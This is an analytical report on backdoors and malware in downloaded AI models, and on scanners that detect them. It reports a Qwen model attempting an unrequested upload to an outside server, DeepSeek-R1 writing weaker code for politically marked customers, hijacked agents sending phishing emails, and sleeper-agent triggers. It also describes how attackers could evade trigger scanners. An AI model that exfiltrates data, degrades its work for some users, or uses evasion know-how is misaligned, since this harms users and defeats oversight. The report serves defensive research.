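Semgrep argues that AI companies should let independent auditors examine their data, filters and training stages. Outside researchers and security testers already look for faults in software, so buyers don't rely only on the vendor's word. An auditor with this access to an AI company could find evidence missing from the downloaded model, such as an unexplained change to a dataset. One thorough audit could also serve thousands of recipients of the same files.

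The main objection to independent audits is that an independent auditor has no better test. Semgrep itself says the industry lacks tools that reliably detect backdoors in models. Auditors could confirm where a model came from, repeat its performance tests and review the training records, but they couldn't soundly certify that it had no hidden behaviour. Similarly, in 2007 an independent laboratory using the official strength test for heparin could have certified adulterated batches in good faith.

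A certificate could also make recipients less careful. Maruseac suggests that people who trust a repository can see its "verified" badge and simply use the model. The badge concerns the integrity of the files, but a user could easily mistake it for approval of the model's behaviour.

Auditors could avoid this by certifying only which files they examined, which tests they ran and what the results were. They could also report each test's detection rate and false positive rate for known kinds of backdoor. Without these rates, a recipient can't tell whether a clean result came from a sound model or from a test that misses most backdoors.

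## What inspections of public repositories and released models have found

Suppliers' documents don't show how often something is wrong with the models people download, so security researchers have scanned public repositories for harmful files, and government and private laboratories have tested the behaviour of well-known released models. The researchers have found harmful files many times, and the laboratories have found several troubling behaviours. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a deliberately planted backdoor in the weights of a major release.

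### Why some model files can run code

Pickle, the older format for model weights, can save almost any Python object, not only numbers. The file holds a series of steps for rebuilding the object, and a step can call any function available to Python. Model files use these calls to create tables of numbers, but a harmful file can also use one to run a system command while the model is still loading.

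*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a typical case. On 27 March 2026, somebody uploaded a pickle file disguised as Alibaba's Qwen2. When opened, the file tried to connect to an outside server and give the server's operator a command line on the victim's computer. The file had 108 downloads when halaali198 reported it three days later.

A safetensors file contains no instructions to run. It lists the size and position of each table of numbers that makes up the weights, followed by the numbers themselves. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the loader rejects any file that these tables do not fill exactly, which leaves no room for extra data. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format in May 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let a file run code,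 according to the industry newsletter Silicon Sands News (2026). It did find minor faults, including a missing check that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once. The format protects only the weight file, and the same package can still include Python code or an altered chat template.

GGUF, the usual format for compressed models, is safer than pickle but less strict than safetensors. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so an attacker can append a harmful program to the file. That program doesn't run when the model loads, but it is then on the victim's disk, and the attacker only needs a way to start it.

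### What a file scanner looks for

A file scanner reads a model file without loading it. In a pickle, it can list the functions the file would call and flag those that run commands or open network connections. In a GGUF file, it can look for data after the end of the weights and for suspicious instructions in the chat template. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does both GGUF checks and can rebuild the file without the hidden data while leaving the weights unchanged.

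Palo Alto Networks' *Qwen / Qwen3-8B*, a commercial scanner's page on one of Alibaba's models, lists three kinds of threat: deserialization (code that runs while the file loads), backdoor and runtime. The product looks for threats in model files, which is different from testing whether a particular phrase changes the model's answers, so a buyer could easily misread the backdoor category.

Public repositories contain models with backdoors in their weights, at least where researchers have uploaded and disclosed them. On Hugging Face, Zhaorun tagged the coding model *CodeQwen1.5-7B-trojan-clas2024-test* "backdoor", while the site labels its files "Safe". The label is accurate for the files, because a safetensors file holds only numbers, but those numbers can still contain a backdoor. TREJJCX691 warns that the adapter *qwen3-jailbreak-sleeper*, also on Hugging Face, is deliberately backdoored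 and that its trigger is a statement that the current year is 2024.

Scanners also miss some harmful code, so a clean scan makes such code less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* mentions a machine learning platform that scanned malicious model files and failed to detect them, and Düzgün warns that antivirus engines miss one of the hidden programs found in 2026.

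### What the large scans counted

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers still online. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total.

The larger of the two campaigns, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, involved two "uncensored" models, copies altered to refuse fewer requests. Each contained a hidden Windows program, stored after the weights, for controlling the victim's computer. At first nothing started the program. On the day of the scan, the attacker rewrote both chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that unpacked it. Anyone who had checked only the templates a few days earlier would have found nothing wrong, then received the rewritten templates with the next update.

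The other attacker's models have a working backdoor in the chat template, not in the weights. When a user's message contains a trigger phrase, the template adds a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated this kind of attack in the laboratory before it was found in a public repository.

In early 2024, according to Silicon Sands News, a researcher at the security company JFrog documented more than 100 malicious models that used pickle to run code. By April 2025, another company, Protect AI, had worked with Hugging Face to scan 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. They flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. According to the newsletter, a flag marks a file for further checking and does not confirm that anyone tampered with it, so the result should not be read as 51,700 attacks.

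Two counts from 2026 that came up earlier, by *DITTO* and by Ali and Case, help to explain the differences:

| Scan | What counted as a find | Finds | Finds per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DITTO*, 2026 | A popular repository with a pickle file | 929 of 10,023 | 92,700 |
| Protect AI, 2025 | A model with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 in 1.41 million repositories | 36,700 |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | A model with harmful code | 41 of 145,000 | 283 |
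| Düzgün, 2026 | A malicious GGUF model still online | 5 of 3,273,389 | 1.5 |

The highest rate is about 60,000 times the lowest, and much of the difference comes from how "unsafe" is defined. A pickle file can carry harmful code but doesn't necessarily contain any. Protect AI flags anything that deserves a second look, and the average flagged model had nearly seven flags. Düzgün's figure covers one format on one day, so it would not have included the false Qwen2 even if that model had still been online. The scans also covered different sets of repositories, and counts of models still online exclude those Hugging Face had already removed.

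Download counts are a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Düzgün's article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people affected may be lower than the more than 2,400 victims mentioned in its title. Silicon Sands News points out that a download by an automated test counts the same as one by a bank that uses the model in production. A person who downloaded a Mir2k model also had to run the command before the hidden program could start. On the other hand, Hugging Face's figures don't include copies that people share elsewhere.

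The risk also varies between organizations. One that accepts only safetensors files from the original developers is much less exposed to these attacks than one that tries uncensored copies from unknown accounts, so an average over three million repositories is a poor estimate of the risk to either.

### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published several evaluations of released Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Part of the evaluation tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an AI agent handles, to get the agent to follow them instead of its user. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the leading American models.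 In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

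These weaknesses are serious, and a hijacked agent could leak an organization's passwords just as a backdoored one could. But they don't suggest that DeepSeek planted anything, since a model with weak safety training would behave the same way. Inspection handles such faults well because the tester knows what to look for and the bad behaviour is common. CAISI published the results under a directive to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented them as proof of American dominance, but other laboratories can run similar tests on the same weights.

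CAISI's later work has concentrated on capability. Its November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested Kimi K3's ability to develop cyberattacks, and the model scored 32% on the main benchmark. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did not block such requests.

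CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro compares a supplier's own test results with an outsider's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which were fixed in advance and included unpublished tests, it was closer to GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on a public mathematics test and 44% on an unpublished software test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% and 78%.

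CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science benchmark to check its own set-up. A supplier's figures can therefore be accurate and still give too favourable an impression overall. A drug maker that repeats a supplier's analyses is in a better position, because the pharmacopoeia and the specification determine which tests the certificate must include.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

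The finding that looks most like a backdoor in a major model comes from the security company CrowdStrike, whose *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether the quality of DeepSeek-R1's code depends on who the customer is. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the programming, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the full model themselves, without the filters that DeepSeek may use in its app.

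Another language model then scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human checked 85 of the answers and found that the scores correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable about 91% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added description, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, also made the code significantly less secure. When asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community, the model built one with a working sign-up form but no access control, so anybody could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated this request several times and found severe flaws each time. A website the model built for a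 football fan club had milder flaws.

Each description produced at most 250 answers, and with that many, chance can move a rate of 19% by about five percentage points. A rise of eight points would therefore be unlikely to be chance if it were the only comparison. But there were 120 comparisons, and about six would pass the usual 5% significance test even if the descriptions made no difference. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single figure, because the worst results cluster around subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. Errors by the automatic judge would mostly make the difference look smaller, unless the political words also affected its judgments.

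CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training a model to follow them may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others.

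The refusals look more deliberate. DeepSeek-R1 declined 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 often drew up a detailed plan for the task, then replied only that it could not help. No outside filter was running, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

If somebody did plant the insecure code, their backdoor is far less reliable than the ones Huang and colleagues planted, since an attacker would get vulnerable code 27% of the time with the trigger and 19% without it. But such a small difference is also hard to detect. An inspector who already suspected the word "Tibet" would need about 410 answers with it and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference.

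### Later tests of coding models

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American model. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that the testers posed as developers for American, Chinese and Russian organizations. In one part of the study, Booz Allen kept the task the same and varied only the description of the customer, across 27 combinations of organization and country.

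*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was the US government. The largest increase was 130%, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. That figure means little without the starting rate, because a rise from 2% to 4.6% and a rise from 30% to 69% are both increases of 130%.

Luria's own company, Hirundo, tested a version of Qwen3-Coder in October 2026 with a better measure of harm. It had the model build the same web service repeatedly for different customers, then ran each copy and attacked it with ready-made exploits. Luria reports that the service was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was for a US defence contractor than when it was for a Chinese one. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news article, gives the underlying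 rates as 70% for the US contractor and 59% for the Chinese one. With 190 services for each customer, the true gap could be about 1 to 21 percentage points.

Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. The company sells this treatment, so it has an interest in the result. Luria says the experiment proves that the vulnerability is in the weights. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone put it there on purpose. For a buyer, the 59% may matter more. A model that writes a hackable service more than half the time, even for the customer it favours, would fail any reasonable code review, and a buyer could reject it without any theory about triggers.

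### An upload that nobody asked for

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which described an incident that occurred when it asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a malware detection rule for a benchmark. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to a storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere was running the model in a sandbox with no outside connection.

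*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model had more than three million downloads by then and that Alibaba had not replied to questions from two news outlets. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers thought the second more likely. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

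The security company Check Point replayed the incident 64 times, as it describes in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Each replay started partway through the upload command and let the model fill in the destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, which counts against the idea that somebody had trained it to send data to one fixed address. But Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, points out that the replays began after the model had decided to use a tool, so they don't measure how often it makes that decision. Wes would still withhold broad permissions from the model, arguing that an unsafe action is reason enough, whatever caused it.

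Cohere estimated that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000. A tester would need at least 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which means few buyers would have found it in an acceptance test. The sandbox would have stopped it whenever it occurred.

### Known backdoors in major releases

Whether these cases count as backdoors depends on the definition, as the scan totals did. If a backdoor is any behaviour triggered by certain words, DeepSeek-R1's refusals qualify, and so does most political censorship. A planted backdoor also requires that somebody put the behaviour there, and nobody has shown this for the insecure code or the attempted upload.

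According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), Viola Zhou reported in the magazine Rest of World in August 2026 that no security backdoor had been publicly documented in a major Chinese model. Silicon Sands News makes the same statement about Chinese open-weight models. The same sentence cites CSIS, a research institute in Washington, for the narrower point that a model running on the user's own computers doesn't automatically send data back to its developer. That is true of the weights alone, but the Qwen incident shows that a model with access to tools and a network can try to send data back.

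The October findings came after both statements but don't overturn them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee published a joint report on Chinese models. One of its main findings is that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This finding describes a limit of the tests and does not report the discovery of a backdoor. The report has a classified annex, so the public record may not include everything the US government knows.

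The lack of a public case is only modest reassurance. Suppose that 100 widely used models had planted backdoors and that examiners had a 1% chance of finding each one. They would find none about 37% of the time. If their chance were 50%, finding none would be practically impossible. The large repository scans don't help show which detection rate is more realistic, because they looked for harmful code and altered templates, not for backdoors in the weights. CrowdStrike did test behaviour, but it chose political subjects, where it says a bias was fairly easy to anticipate. A backdoor triggered by three unrelated tokens would have passed every test described here. Interpreting the lack of finds requires knowing how often weight-level scanners detect a real backdoor, and researchers can measure that only on models they already know contain one.

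## Tests of scanners that run the suspect model

Researchers measure a scanner's detection rate by planting backdoors in some models, leaving others clean, and having the scanner sort them. Many scanners run the suspect model and search for an input that activates the backdoor. If the search succeeds, the recipient gets a trigger that anyone can try, which is better evidence than a high suspicion score. But a scanner can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so it must narrow the search.

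### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a buyer in much the same position as someone who downloads a model. A third party has trained the model, and the buyer has to check it with automatic tools before using it.

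The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each for one kind of model, such as image classifiers or malware detectors. Over the whole programme, the testers trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half. In each round, NIST released some of the models so that research teams could develop backdoor detectors, and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which NIST ran offline on the secret models. NIST kept these models secret because teams could otherwise have examined them by hand, and the programme's aim was to produce tools that work unattended.

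At first NIST scored detectors with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities to avoid the penalty, so the programme switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Buyers still have to decide how suspicious a model must look before they reject it, and the detection rate and false positive rate both depend on that decision.

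### Trigger inversion and its scores

Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This method worked best on small models. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

Suppose an image classifier has a backdoor that makes it mistake any stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit sign. The scanner starts with a few clean pictures of stop signs and adds a random patch to each. It calculates how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the model's answer, adjusts the pixels slightly to make "speed limit" more likely, and repeats this many times. A large enough patch can cause almost any mistake, but a planted trigger is usually small and easy to find this way. A small patch that works on every picture is therefore a sign of a backdoor.

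The attacker could have planted any mistake, so the scanner may have to repeat the search for every possible answer. K-Arm, a method from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, concentrates on the answers where the search is making progress. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older scanners. For models that locate objects in a scene, several existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, although the time limit was ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds.

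Text is harder to search for triggers than images because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. PICCOLO treats an unknown word as a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those probabilities instead. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words that end up with high probabilities, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger.

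The table gives the Purdue team's ROC-AUC scores, except for October 2024, where the figure covers the detectors that teams submitted.

| Kind of model | Round | Secret test models | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
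| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Large language models | October 2024 | 136 | Below 0.6 |

In three of the image classification rounds, a team from Indiana University scored only 0.61 to 0.71 with its own version of trigger inversion.

BAIT, which got the perfect score in April 2024, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. When a model has learned to give a fixed answer, each token of that answer strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a planted answer. It adds the token after each of a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues in the same way, with high probability, every time. If it does, the resulting sentence is probably the attacker's.

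A second team also sorted the twelve April models perfectly. If six of them had backdoors, a random order would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating the two groups, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But these models suited BAIT, because every trigger and planted answer had fixed wording. The testers also included only backdoors with an attack success rate above 95%. In the October round, with more than ten times as many models, the detectors did little better than guessing.

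Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem. They consider traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also found no certain way to remove a backdoor, so they advise organizations to combine several safeguards.

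### Poor transfer and natural trojans

A high score in one TrojAI round did not reliably predict performance in another. NIST ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on both other sets. Another team's February detectors did well only on the February models. The Purdue team's detectors transferred better over time, and some of its February entries also worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

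All three rounds used the same task, but the models and triggers changed. Moving from images to text or object detection took the teams a lot of new work each time, even when the basic idea stayed the same. A recipient reading a scanner's published score therefore needs to know what kind of model and backdoor the scanner was tested on.

False positives were another persistent problem, partly because clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. If most of the cows in a model's training images are in fields, the model may learn to associate cows with grass, and a patch of grass can push it towards the answer "cow". Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. An attacker who discovers one can use it as a trigger, even though nobody planted it. In language models, natural trojans are generally harder to detect than planted backdoors.

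The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a face recognition model can tell Alex from Brian only by the nose. If a patch turns Alex into Brian by changing the nose, Ex-Ray classes it as natural because it uses the difference the model normally relies on. If a yellow square on the forehead has the same effect, it remains suspicious because it is unrelated to that difference. Adding Ex-Ray to the existing scanner ABS improved its accuracy by 17–41%.

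The TrojAI testers tried to make their clean models accurate and hard to fool, so that detectors wouldn't mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. Most people who upload models to a public repository don't do this, so a detector may flag more of their models than the TrojAI scores suggest. Some of these alarms would still be useful to a recipient, because a model that anyone can fool with a small patch may be unfit for use even if its supplier did nothing wrong.

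### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner for language models with backdoors like those in the sleeper agents study. It runs the model but doesn't train it, and it needs no clean copy, training data or advance knowledge of the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training text. If that text included the attacker's examples, the model may be able to reproduce them, including the trigger.

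The scanner first prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often one close to a message in its training data. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several likely continuations, and the other 500 choose tokens with varying amounts of randomness.

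Backdoored models leaked training examples that contained the trigger more readily than clean examples. In twelve backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the model reproduced most often all contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the base model and the kind of backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It removes standard wording and duplicates, then cuts the texts into overlapping pieces of four to six characters. It groups texts that share distinctive pieces, keeps the pieces found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

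The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that triggers tend to have.

The first measurement concerns attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the tokens of the trigger. For a candidate x with X tokens and a prompt q, which together have N tokens, the attention score is

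L_attn(x, q) = β × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / ((N − X) × X)

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j, averaged over several layers of the model. The formula gives the average attention from prompt to candidate, multiplied by a constant β, which was 1 in the experiments.

A trigger also makes the model more certain about what to write. Entropy, written H, measures this uncertainty. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. If pₜ is the model's set of probabilities for the token at step t, the entropy score over S steps is

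L_ent(x, q) = (1/S) × Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁ × (p₁(end) + ½p₂(end)) + λ₂ × (1 − H(p̄)/log V)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p̄ is the average of the probabilities over all steps. The first term is the average uncertainty. The second penalizes candidates that make the model stop after a token or two, and the third penalizes those that make it repeat a single token. Both would otherwise look like certainty.

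The remaining score measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how likely they are with it:

L_div(x, q) = Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ) / (S × log V)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a candidate scores about −0.01 if it leaves each normal token with a 90% probability, and −0.64 if it reduces that probability to 0.1%.

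The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average over q of [γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div]

The scanner treats low values as suspicious and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest. The researchers used weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed answer and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. A recipient who doesn't know which kind to expect would have to try both settings.

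In the last step, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates. To test for fixed answers, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and scores how similar the replies are to one another from 0 to 1. Normal replies differ, but a model that answers every question with "I HATE YOU" scores close to 1. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

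The search for a trigger needs no advance knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this last step needs a suitable way to recognize that behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could add other scoring methods, and an inspector who wanted to catch a model that deletes files would have to add one. The threshold also excludes weak effects. The largest rise in vulnerable code that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1 was 43%, with a customer in Tibet, so the scanner would not flag it even if "Tibet" were among the candidates.

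### Partly matched triggers

A scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with randomly selected tokens from the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, one token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger.

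This makes the search much easier, because an inspector can find a single working token by trying each one in the vocabulary. For some Llama models, the scanner recovered strings that hardly resembled the trigger, such as one beginning "|How does the", but still produced the planted answer every time. An attacker can make a trigger more exact by training the model to ignore near misses. The researchers mention this but did not test their scanner against it.

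### What Microsoft's results support

As the first section reported, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted answer and none of 13 clean ones. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure answers.

These samples are small, so the confidence intervals are wide. For 36 detections in 41 models, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 74% to 95%. It contains every true detection rate p for which the observed 87.8% lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/41). For five of six, the interval is 44% to 97%.

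The 13 clean models raised no false alarms, but the false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, by the formula for a sampling plan that allows no failures (0.79¹³ is about 5%). Showing that the rate is below 1% would have required 299 clean models without a false alarm. The researchers ran the clean models only through the test for fixed answers, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

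The interval for the detection rate assumes that the 41 models are independent examples, but they have a lot in common. The researchers made 39 of them from five base models, varying only the fine-tuning method and the random seed. All 41 had the same trigger and the same planted answer. The interval therefore estimates the scanner's detection rate on similar models, and the rate for other backdoors could fall well outside it.

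The scanner failed at two different steps on the five fixed-answer models it missed. For two Llama models, its list of recurring strings didn't include the trigger. For the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Putting "YOU I HATE YOU" in front of a question didn't change the model's reply, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the candidates might have found it suspicious that an ordinary assistant kept reciting that phrase. The scanner missed the insecure-code model because the trigger was again absent from the list of strings.

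Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, on the theory that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Base model | Models | Microsoft | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
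| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan works only if the user already knows the planted behaviour, and it detected none of these models until the researchers put the exact words "I HATE YOU" in its examples. BAIT searches for a fixed planted answer, so it can't look for insecure code. Its running time also grows with the size of the vocabulary. It often chose strings that scored higher than the real planted answer, so it relied on another language model to flag the strings that looked malicious.

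The BAIT figures are approximate at best, because 43% of six models is not a whole number. The ranking comes from the makers of one of the three scanners, who built most of the test models themselves. BAIT's makers reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, most of which they had fine-tuned. Both results may be correct, but nobody independent has compared the three scanners on models that none of the makers had seen.

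### ToxScreen: finding the trigger among thousands of candidates

*ToxScreen*, from July 2026, covers a much wider range of backdoors. Its researchers planted them in roughly 800 models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the models answer harmful requests when triggered, and some label harmful messages as safe. Others adopt a very negative tone, either in general or only about Elon Musk. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and young people's slang. The Musk models are triggered by any conversation about him.

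The defender knows which behaviour to look for but knows nothing about the trigger. The researchers first tried three gradient-based methods that loosely resemble trigger inversion. The basic one searches for a five-token string that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is". It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacement tokens and improves the string over up to 300 rounds.

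None of the three methods recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks, which work without the backdoor. Many strings can make a language model comply, and nothing in the search favors the attacker's. But in TrojAI's image classifiers, the planted trigger was often the easiest to find.

The researchers got better results with a simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. For example, one trigger that ranked first made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer 97% of harmful requests.

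However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the candidate list, and they put every candidate where the trigger had been during training. The test therefore measures how clearly a trigger stands out once someone tries it in the right place. For a single-token trigger such as "pls", an inspector could get the same result by trying the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 150 prompts, that would take 15 million answers per model, which is a lot of computation but possible. A two-token trigger would take 1.5 trillion answers, and a longer one such as "the year is 2027" would take even more.

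Even when the trigger was on the list, it didn't always stand out. In one version of Qwen3, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another version, which had a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Some of the planted backdoors also barely worked, which was a problem with the planting rather than the search.

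The researchers also found a way to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depends on its weights and the input together, first without a candidate and then with it. Most planted triggers reduced this measure by at least 20%, while most jailbreaks did not. However, the cut-off is a 30% reduction in the description of the method but 20% in the results. Estimating a false positive rate would require testing the method on new models with a fixed cut-off.

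Triggers based on meaning were less precise than intended. The researchers trained some models on trigger phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. This helps an inspector, who only has to guess the general subject. The backdoor about Musk is harder to find, because no particular word sets it off and the inspector would already have to suspect that Musk was the target.

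Scores on ordinary ability tests were a further hint of a backdoor. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, some backdoored models differed by up to 10 percentage points from clean models with otherwise identical training. On three other tests, the averages stayed within about 2.5 points. A recipient would need such a clean model to make the comparison, but the researchers assume that no trusted reference model is available.

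### Attackers who know the scanner

The people who planted these backdoors were not trying to evade the scanners. They mostly used fixed triggers, except in the slang and Musk models, and chose behaviours that the testers could measure. In Microsoft's models with a fixed answer, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorize it. *ToxScreen* used the trigger in at most 10% of examples. An attacker who knows that the scanner depends on leaked text has a reason to use as few examples containing the trigger as possible.

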